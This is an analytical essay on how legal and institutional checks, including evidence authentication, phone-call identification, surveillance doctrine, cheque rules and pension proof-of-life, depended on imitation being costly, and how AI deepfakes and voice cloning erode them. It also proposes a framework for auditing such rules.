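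Judges began to ask for such tests after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial courts to consider a technique's error rate. The ruling put considerable pressure on handwriting analysis, according to the University of Warwick. *Expert handwriting testimony*, a law student's note, reports that federal appeals courts and trial judges disagreed about how reliable the analysis was. Some trial judges compromised. In *United States v. Hines* (1999), for example, the judge let the examiner point out similarities but not say who had written the document.

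Courts relied on handwriting and fingerprint experts for decades before asking how often those experts were wrong. Issues in Science and Technology's *Fingerprints* warns that experts and judges may overlook a technique's weaknesses for a long time if nobody challenges it in court.

### Telephone calls

The telephone made it easy to pass for someone else, because a caller did not have to show his face. Courts had relied on the fact that witnesses could usually say whom they had spoken to in person, but a clerk who took a phone call often could not identify the caller.

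In the late 1880s, little more than a decade after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, the Missouri Supreme Court considered whether a telephone conversation could be used as evidence if the caller did not recognise the voice on the other end. In *Wolfe v. Missouri Pacific Railway*, it held that a conversation with a business could be, because a business that installed a telephone was inviting people to deal with it that way. The court compared such a call to walking into a shop and speaking to an unknown clerk.

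Courts were stricter about incoming calls. According to the drafters' notes to Rule 901, written in the 1970s, judges agreed that a caller's own statement of his identity was not enough. They also required other evidence, such as recognition of the voice or a detail that few people could know. For outgoing calls, Rule 901(b)(6) accepts evidence that someone dialled the number the phone company had assigned to a person or business, along with circumstances showing that the right party answered.

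Voice cloning makes it harder to identify an incoming caller by voice, but it weakens the rule for outgoing calls much less, because that rule works like calling someone back on a known number.

### Photocopiers and file sharing

Copyright owners lost a different protection, the labour of copying. A scholar who copied out a journal article by hand spent an evening on it and did the publisher little harm, so publishers had no reason to sue. Surden mentions intellectual property as another field in which new technology can remove practical obstacles that the law had relied on.

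The Xerox 914, the first popular office photocopier, went on sale in 1959. By 1970 the library of the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, was copying about 930,000 journal pages a year for researchers. A medical publisher sued over this copying and lost in *Williams & Wilkins v. United States* (1973). The court noted the general agreement that scholars could copy whole articles by hand, and saw no reason to treat machine copying differently. The Supreme Court split evenly, which left the ruling in place.

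Congress responded to the photocopier in the Copyright Act of 1976, 17 years after the machine appeared. The act allowed libraries to make single copies for readers but not to copy systematically as a substitute for subscriptions. Publishers then set up a clearing house that sold permission to copy, so a fee partly replaced the labour that had once limited copying.

Courts moved faster on music. The file-sharing service Napster opened in 1999, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2001. Users moved to other services, and between 2003 and 2008 the record industry took legal action against about 35,000 people. A 2003 Pew survey found that about 35 million American adults downloaded music, so the campaign reached roughly one downloader in a thousand. One defendant, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. That is a very large penalty (S in the deterrence condition),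 but with a probability (p) of one in a thousand, the expected penalty is only $222 per downloader.

Licensed shops and streaming services probably did more to reduce copying, since they gave people the songs they wanted at a low price. That remedy does not work against forgery. Someone who downloads a song will often settle for a cheap legal copy, but the driver of the red car wants a court to believe something false, and there is no legal substitute for that.

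### Following a suspect

Judges have discussed cost most openly in cases about police surveillance. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and courts usually ask whether the police invaded an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. What people expect depends partly on what surveillance the police can afford, so cost is relevant in these cases in a way it seldom is under Rule 901.

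In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper hidden in a drum of chloroform to help follow a car. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, but left open whether round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen would be different. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents tracked a Jeep by GPS for 28 days. The majority ruled against the government because the agents had physically attached a device to the vehicle.

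Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the length of the tracking mattered more. He observed that long surveillance used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". In the extracts that Gillman, Graber and Whittington published as *United States v. Jones*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that cheap, secret tracking escapes the ordinary checks on the police, which are limited resources and community hostility.

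Neither opinion gave figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what federal agents would spend to track one suspect for 28 days, including pay and running costs but not equipment.

| Method | Cost of 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pursuit with five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
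| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier (Sprint, 2009 prices) | $30 | $0.04 |

In "Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance," Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani propose that a new tracking technique should count as a search if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. By their figures, a beeper was only about 2.6 times cheaper than tailing a suspect with five cars, but GPS was nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper. This fits the Supreme Court's decisions, which found no search in *Knotts*, where police used a beeper, but found one in *Jones*, where they used GPS. Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. Their test also compares each technique only with the one before it, so three successive fivefold drops could make tracking 125 times cheaper without any of the new techniques counting as a search.

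Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion in *Jones*, raised a more basic objection. Earlier cases suggested that a large team could lawfully have watched Jones for four weeks, so it was unclear why doing the same thing cheaply should be unlawful. An answer follows from Alito's reasoning. Watching someone for that long was so expensive that the police did it only in unusually important investigations. Cheap tracking removes that limit, even if each individual case looks the same. Alito therefore left open whether long tracking might be lawful for extraordinary offences, which police might have paid to investigate by the old method.

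In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the government had obtained 12,898 records of where a robbery suspect's phone had been over 127 days. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the police could now get such a history "at practically no expense". The Supreme Court held that obtaining the records was a search and generally required a warrant. The ruling answered most of a question the Court had left open in *Knotts* 35 years earlier.

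In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court went further and ruled that obtaining even a short stretch of location data is a search. Police investigating a bank robbery had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres at the time. Cost alone cannot explain the ruling, since following one man for two hours was never very expensive. But in the past, police could not have followed a robber before they knew who he was, however much they spent.

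A warrant requirement restores some of the effort that searches used to take, because an officer has to persuade a judge before searching. This works on the police because courts can exclude evidence that officers obtain unlawfully. A forger doesn't ask for permission, so courts can only make it harder for the forgery to succeed.

### The case that AI is nothing new

In most of these episodes, judges started with an analogy, comparing a photograph to a map, a phone call to a visit to a shop, or a photocopy to a scholar's handwritten notes. The analogies let courts decide cases quickly but tended to ignore scale, as in the photocopying case. They can also mislead jurors. *Objective Brains, Prejudicial Images* argues that people in court may mistake a brain scan, which experts construct and select, for a plain photograph of madness.

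In the law of evidence, judges responded to new media by requiring a person who could vouch for them, and became less demanding with experience. California courts made this change quickly for digital photographs. In *People v. Beckley* (2010), an appeal court refused to accept a photograph from the social network MySpace without a witness to the scene or an expert who could say that nobody had faked it. In *In re K.B.* (2015), another appeal court declined to follow that decision. By then, photo-editing software had been widely available for years, and trials had continued to function.

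This history is good evidence that courts can keep working while forgery gets easier, but weaker evidence that they kept catching forgeries, since successful ones go unnoticed. Courts' experience with handwriting and fingerprints suggests that they can accept a method for most of a century without knowing its error rate.

### What is different this time

Earlier technologies mostly made one kind of copying easier at a time. The spirit photographer William Mumler could add a ghost to a portrait, but photography did not help him imitate the dead person's writing or voice. Generative AI can imitate a person's appearance, writing and voice, which matters because courts often check one kind of evidence against another.

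Suppose a judge thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and one party supports it with a video, a voicemail and a chain of emails. Each is ten times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. If faking each one takes a separate skill, the three together favour the claim by 1,000 to one, and a judge who accepts it has about a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If anyone who can fake one can just as easily fake the others, they favour it by only about ten to one, and the chance of being wrong is about one in 11.

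AI also makes testimony vouching for evidence less reliable, unless the witness saw the event herself. Someone who only recognises a voice or a style of writing can be fooled, as Malvolio was when the maid imitated Olivia's handwriting, and far more people can now produce such imitations.

Earlier inventions often also created new ways to check evidence. Photography helped the Supreme Court expose a forged land grant, and telephone companies kept lists of numbers and later logs of calls. A register of AI output like the one Hany Farid proposed would be a similar check, though it would miss output from models run on private computers.

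The difference is therefore greatest when all the evidence comes from one party's phone and computer. A bank's payment record or a carrier's call log would still count in full in the calculation above, as outside records did against Craig Wright. When a landlord and a tenant dispute what one of them said on the phone, the only outside record may be that a call took place.

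## Can the next gap be predicted before it opens?

Congress responded to the photocopier 17 years after the first popular model went on sale, and by then libraries were copying journals in bulk. Surden argues that lawmakers can act sooner, because they can tell early on which costs a new technology will lower. They can therefore use his three questions to find weak rules that nobody has yet exploited.

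In 2007 Surden applied this method to radio tags, small chips that a reader can identify through a bag or a wall. If most goods carried one, a stranger could learn what was in a closed briefcase. That had always been so difficult that no law against it was needed. The reasoning still looks sound, but Surden assumed that the tags would spread. Nearly twenty years later, drink cans, one of his examples, still carry ordinary barcodes. His method is better for finding a weak rule than for predicting when it will fail.

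### Five questions for any rule

A court, bank or regulator can apply the same reasoning to any rule that depends on recognising a person or a document. It should first identify what the rule protects. Checking the signature on a cheque protects the money in the customer's account, so a perfect copy of the signature matters only if somebody loses money.

The next question is what the rule implicitly relies on being hard to fake. One way to find out is to suppose that anyone can easily make a perfect fake and see what stops working. If anyone can clone a voice, a mother's recognition of her son's voice on the phone is weak evidence that he is calling, but calling him back on his own number works as well as before.

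It is harder to estimate how far and how soon the cost will fall. The deterrence condition helps because a fall in cost has no effect until forgery becomes profitable. Suppose a convincing fake costs £100,000 today and the cost halves every year, while the chance of detection stays at one in five and the sanction at £20,000.

| Amount at stake | Price below which a forgery pays | Year in which the price falls below it |
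|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £76,000 | 1 |
| £10,000 | £4,000 | 5 |
| £6,000 | £800 | 7 |

In this invented example, the price of forgery falls by 94 per cent in four years, but forgery only becomes worthwhile in a £10,000 dispute in the fifth. A committee that looked for fakes in such disputes in the fourth year would find few and might conclude that the fears were exaggerated. Real forgers don't calculate so precisely, but large frauds should still come before forgeries in ordinary disputes. Arup's loss of HK$200 million therefore suggests that forgery will later reach disputes over much smaller sums.

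The auditor should then look for something else that would stop the forger or limit the damage, and ask whether it would fail for the same reason. Another witness who recognises the voice adds little. A cryptographic key, a bank's own records or a rule that moves the loss to someone else will work however good the imitation is. Sanctions and cross-examination are less dependable, because they work only once somebody is suspicious.

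Frank on Fraud's *Deepfake Fraud Testimony Caught In Court By Judge* reports that the judge in *Mendones*, the California case with the faked video witness, ordered the plaintiffs to say under oath whether they had used AI, whether they had edited photographs and which messaging apps they had used. One plaintiff admitted that the video exhibits involved AI but blamed the witness for supplying them, and neither plaintiff attended the final hearing. The questions would have been just as awkward for someone with a flawless fake, but the judge asked them only because these videos were poor.

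Finally, someone has to be able to fix the rule in time. A bank can change its procedures in weeks, while a federal evidence rule published next summer would take effect in December 2029. If fixing a rule takes longer than the cost of imitation takes to fall, someone must start before anyone can show harm.

### One rule that fails and one that passes

| Question | Identifying a voice, Rule 901(b)(5) | Paying a forged cheque, Uniform Commercial Code |
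|---|---|---|
| What does the rule protect? | Jurors, from false recordings | The money in a customer's account |
| What cost did it rely on? | Finding a gifted mimic or a skilled tape editor | Finding a practised forger |
| How far has that cost fallen? | To a few dollars | To almost nothing |
| Is there a second support? | A weak one, since the witness may sincerely believe the clone | A strong one, since the bank normally bears the first loss however good the forgery is |
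| Who can repair it, and how fast? | The federal rule-makers, in 2029 at the earliest | Each bank, at once, with services such as positive pay |
| Result | Fails | Passes, though cheques may become dearer |

The cost of imitation has fallen sharply for both rules, so a forecast of the technology alone would not have distinguished them. They differ in what supports them besides that cost and in how quickly they can be fixed.

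Both conclusions were reached in hindsight, though, and it is easy to see that a rule relied on imitation being costly once it no longer is. Proof of life for pensions is a fairer test of prediction, because no court or legislature has yet had to deal with its failure.

### Proving that a pensioner is alive

A pension fund keeps paying until it learns that the pensioner has died, and a relative with access to the bank account may hide the death to keep receiving the money. Many funds therefore ask for regular proof of life. This check used to rely on the difficulty of impersonating a dead pensioner at a bank counter.

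The Henan Daily report *从“举报纸”到“刷脸” 高龄津贴认证“两难”加速破解* (苏, 2026) describes what replaced counter visits in parts of the Chinese city of Zhengzhou. For his 89-year-old father to keep receiving an old-age allowance, one man had to photograph him every month holding that day's newspaper. The father lived in a care home nearly 30 kilometres away. Community staff refused videos because they feared AI fakes, and accepted only photographs that included something with an official date, such as a newspaper or a television news broadcast.

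This check fails the free-fake test. The newspaper is meant to prove the date, but anyone can buy one and use image software to put it into the hands of a man who died last year. Staff had also turned down video, which is usually harder to fake than a photo. The check burdened the honest son, though a dishonest one could have faked the picture without leaving home.

The city brought back a yearly face scan by app on 5 June 2026, but face scans are vulnerable too. *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？* (马, 于 and 王, 2026) reports a case in Hangzhou in which two men turned strangers' photographs into videos of nodding, blinking faces and used them to get into shopping accounts. Such attacks once required a professional gang, but now they can be done with open-source tools and a phone.

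Zhengzhou's system still passes, because the city also compares its list with death records every month and with household registrations every quarter. A relative with a perfect fake would still have to hide the death from doctors, undertakers and officials, which AI hardly helps with.

India depends on faces on a much larger scale. ProKerala's *Govt records 25.8 pc rise in digital life certificates* (2026) reports that pensioners generated 19.4 million digital life certificates between April and November 2026, and that 77 per cent of them used face authentication, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. Akila News' *પેન્શનરો માટે મોટી રાહત* (2026) explains that face authentication helps old people whose fingerprints have worn away. In June, India's Home Ministry warned that deepfakes might get past face and liveness checks, though it said it was not suggesting that anyone had compromised a particular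 system, according to IANS's *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (2026).

If the audit is right, the gap should open first where a fund relies on a selfie and cannot see the death records, as will often be the case with pensions paid abroad. The United Nations staff pension fund, which pays retirees in many countries, regularly updates the deepfake detection in its app, according to Burt (2026), in *UNJSPF biometric system delivers faster pension payments with less fraud*. Such checks can also reject living pensioners. Suppose a fund pays 10,000 people abroad and six families are hiding a death. A check that catches all six but wrongly rejects one living pensioner in a hundred will flag about 106 people, about 100 of them alive. A local official should therefore visit or call after a failed scan, before anyone stops the pension.

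Gaps here can be closed quickly. Zhengzhou's notice came on 3 June and the app was working two days later, although on 8 June many community offices were still asking for photographs because nobody had formally told them to stop. For company pension schemes, Professional Pensions' *How AI deepfakes are becoming the new frontier of pension fraud* notes that no explicit guidance yet mentions deepfakes, and advises trustees to map their proof-of-life process from end to end, which they can do without waiting for a regulator.

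### Rules that name their price

Some rules adjust to a change in cost without being amended. *Law's Cost Disease* (2025), by the law professor Michael Abramowicz, studies such rules in relation to the price of legal work rather than the cost of imitation. The title comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed that labour-intensive services become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

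Abramowicz argues that much of procedure and doctrine depends on what lawyers and trials cost, though judges seldom admit it. Courts enforce standard-form contracts partly because reviewing every term for fairness would be expensive. Legislatures may set very long prison sentences so that prosecutors, who lack the time to try every case, can press defendants to plead guilty. If AI made prosecution cheap, defendants might serve longer sentences than legislators wanted.

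Other rules mention cost explicitly. He calls these automatic stabilisers, economists' term for taxes and benefits that steady an economy without new legislation. American federal judges must refuse discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, if it is unduly expensive for the needs of the case, so they can allow more of it when searching documents becomes cheaper. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court made the cost of extra procedure one factor in deciding how much of a hearing the government owes someone. Even these rules may adjust slowly, because judges' sense of what is expensive depends partly on what they are used to.

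The nearest equivalent for imitation is the requirement in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code that a bank's security procedure be commercially reasonable. A voiceprint could meet that requirement one year and fail it a few years later with no change in the statute's wording, though it might still meet it if other banks were just as slow to replace theirs.

Rule 901(a) could work the same way. How easily someone could have faked a familiar voice affects what a reasonable jury could conclude from it, so the general standard should become harder to meet as cloning improves. Rule 901(b)(5) hinders this because it lists voice identification as an example of sufficient evidence, however good cloning becomes.

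A rule could treat recognising a voice as enough to authenticate a recording unless a convincing clone was cheap to make at the time. But the parties would then have to prove the state of the technology in every case, which a tenant with one recording could not afford. A public body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology could instead publish an annual assessment for all courts to use.

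Abramowicz also suggests an easier step, which is for judges to say when cost explains a decision, even if the cost has not yet changed. A judge might write that she is admitting a 2016 recording on a relative's word because faking it then would have taken a studio. A later judge could see at once that this reason does not cover a 2026 recording.

His point about sentences is a reason for caution about heavier penalties for forgery. They make up for poor detection, but they will probably remain even if provenance records later make forgers easy to catch.

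### When both sides get cheaper lawyers

AI may not make disputes cheaper for the victims of fakes, even though a language model can search 5,000 disclosed documents for anachronisms in an evening. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that clients pay for an outcome, such as winning a case, which often depends on doing better than the other side. If both sides' lawyers become more productive, each may have to do more work to reach the same result.

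Their main example is discovery. Digital files made each document quicker to search, but there were far more documents, and lawyers could overwhelm the other side with requests or irrelevant pages. Among Fortune 200 companies, average spending on larger lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues accept that there is too little evidence to show that digitisation caused the rise. They add that judges may respond to cheaper discovery by allowing more of it. This is what Abramowicz's stabiliser is supposed to do, and it can leave total spending as high as before.

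The same could happen with challenges to evidence. Suppose AI cuts the cost of answering a challenge to a document from £300 to £30. If one side used to challenge 20 documents and now challenges 500, because a chatbot writes the notices, the other side's bill rises from £6,000 to £15,000. If each challenge takes a judge ten minutes, the judge's time rises from just over three hours to 83. Curl and colleagues expect judges facing such an increase to take longer or to delegate more to assistants. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI agents that may file lawsuits themselves in the course of their work.

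An auditor should give less weight to a safeguard that depends on a judge's attention, because it weakens as the number of disputes grows. A hearing on every disputed recording is a strong protection when there are three recordings but a weak one when there are three hundred.

### Why the forecast may be wrong

Successful fakes don't appear in the statistics, so the survey of federal judges could not count them. Police in Murcia, Spain, arrested a man accused of using a live face-altering deepfake in 38 attempts to obtain electronic signature certificates under more than 30 identities. According to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), the software briefly failed and showed his real face. Without that failure, any certificate he obtained would have been recorded as a successful identity check.

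Attackers also look for the weakest point, which may not be the one an auditor is studying. 马 and colleagues explain that the men in Hangzhou installed an app that replaced the phone's camera and fed the fake video straight to the shopping platform, rather than holding a fake up to a camera. An auditor who had measured only the quality of fake faces would have missed this method. A researcher at Fudan University told them that platforms struggle to run elaborate checks on every request, which leaves defenders with higher costs than attackers. Strengthening one rule can also shift fraud to areas it doesn't cover, as may have happened when British refund rules excluded payments sent abroad.

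Institutions also adapt, which can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. If trustees read about deepfakes and start matching their members against death records, the predicted fraud will never come, and the warning will seem exaggerated. Institutions can adapt badly too, as the offices that demanded newspapers did.

### Legislate early, keep a draft ready, or wait for the courts?

Abramowicz thinks the best time to prepare is before most people expect a change, because few of them yet have a position to defend. After the change, those who benefit from it will resist reform. Surden suggests adding a second safeguard while the old difficulty still protects people, so that some protection remains when the difficulty disappears.

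The law professor Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues for restraint in legislating for new technology. He says new inventions cause wonder, then fear, then legislation that ages badly. One of his examples is a 1901 Minnesota act that required lift operators to hold a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He argues that general law is usually enough, because fraud is wrong whatever tool the fraudster uses. Similarly, if a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, defamation law already covers a company that learns of the falsehood and keeps publishing it.

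He gives several reasons to expect early statutes to be poor. Legislators cannot know how a technology will develop or what risks different people would accept. Large companies have the most influence over the wording, and small competitors may be unable to afford compliance. Amending rules takes so long that agencies leave outdated ones in place. He accepts that the law must sometimes change, but wants the changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

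His argument is convincing about wrongdoing. Forging a will was a crime before image generators, and a statute against forging one with AI would add little. The argument also supports the complaint that draft Rule 901(c) should cover all fakes, not only those made with generative AI. It is much weaker where both parties are innocent. Under fraud law, the man with the cloned voice should pay, but he has vanished, and either the bank or its customer must bear the loss. Courts also cannot easily develop a rule whose text already settles the matter, as Rule 901(b)(5) largely does for voices.

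Keeping a draft rule in reserve, as the federal evidence committee has done with Rule 901(c), avoids making a rule based on a guess. But the committee is waiting until the rule is needed, and undetected fakes make that need hard to see. Holding the draft back would be more useful if the committee announced in advance what evidence would lead it to publish the draft.

Legislatures can choose among responses by asking how much each depends on the forecast. Rules about who bears a loss hardly depend on it, so legislatures can adopt them early. Britain's refund scheme, for example, would have been useful even if cloning had never improved. A rule that defines a technology and sets a standard for it needs an accurate forecast, so it should usually wait for better evidence or include a review deadline.

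### Signs that a gap has opened

Counts of detected fakes are a poor guide, so an auditor needs other signs, such as the people who run a check losing trust in it and devising a new one. Zhengzhou's community staff had no figures on deepfakes, but by demanding newspapers they showed that they no longer trusted an ordinary photograph.

Another warning sign is a market in ready-made fakes. In March 2026 police in the Chinese city of Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 moving face videos to beat facial recognition, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). Production on that scale suggests that some of the fakes work. The price of such a video also directly measures the cost of imitation, and investigators can find it without catching any users.

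Deliberate tests give earlier warning. In an interview in *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级* (崔, 2026), the security specialist Wei Jiaqi recommends attacking face checks with the newest generators, including methods the defenders have not seen, and sharing samples of real attacks across the industry. If a check blocked 98 per cent of fakes last year and blocks 80 per cent today, it is failing, even if no customer has complained.

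Disputes over who should pay are a later sign. 经视直播's *AI合成人脸盗刷13万警方已立案* (2026) reports that in January a thief synthesised the face of a Chinese bank customer, Ms Bai, to open a digital wallet linked to her account. Over eight days the thief moved out more than 132,000 yuan (about $19,000) in 68 transfers in the early hours. The money was compensation for her brother's death at work. Police ruled out Ms Bai as the person who made the transfers, but the bank said they had not triggered its risk model, and in December she was preparing to sue. 北京青年报's *AI伪造人脸能通关，安全防线需主动补位* (2026) notes that China already has a rule that face recognition should not be the only means of verification, but Ms Bai says she never received a verification code.

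Auditors can also estimate how many fakes they are missing if they have two independent ways of finding them. For example, a pension fund's face check might catch 40 false claims in a year while a match against death records finds 20, with five claims on both lists. The face check caught five of the 20 claims found through the records, or one in four, so its 40 catches are probably a quarter of a total of about 160. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. The estimate will be too low if the most skilled fraudsters escape both checks, but a fund that sees the face check's share fall from one in two to one in four has good reason to act, even if it caught fewer fakes than before.
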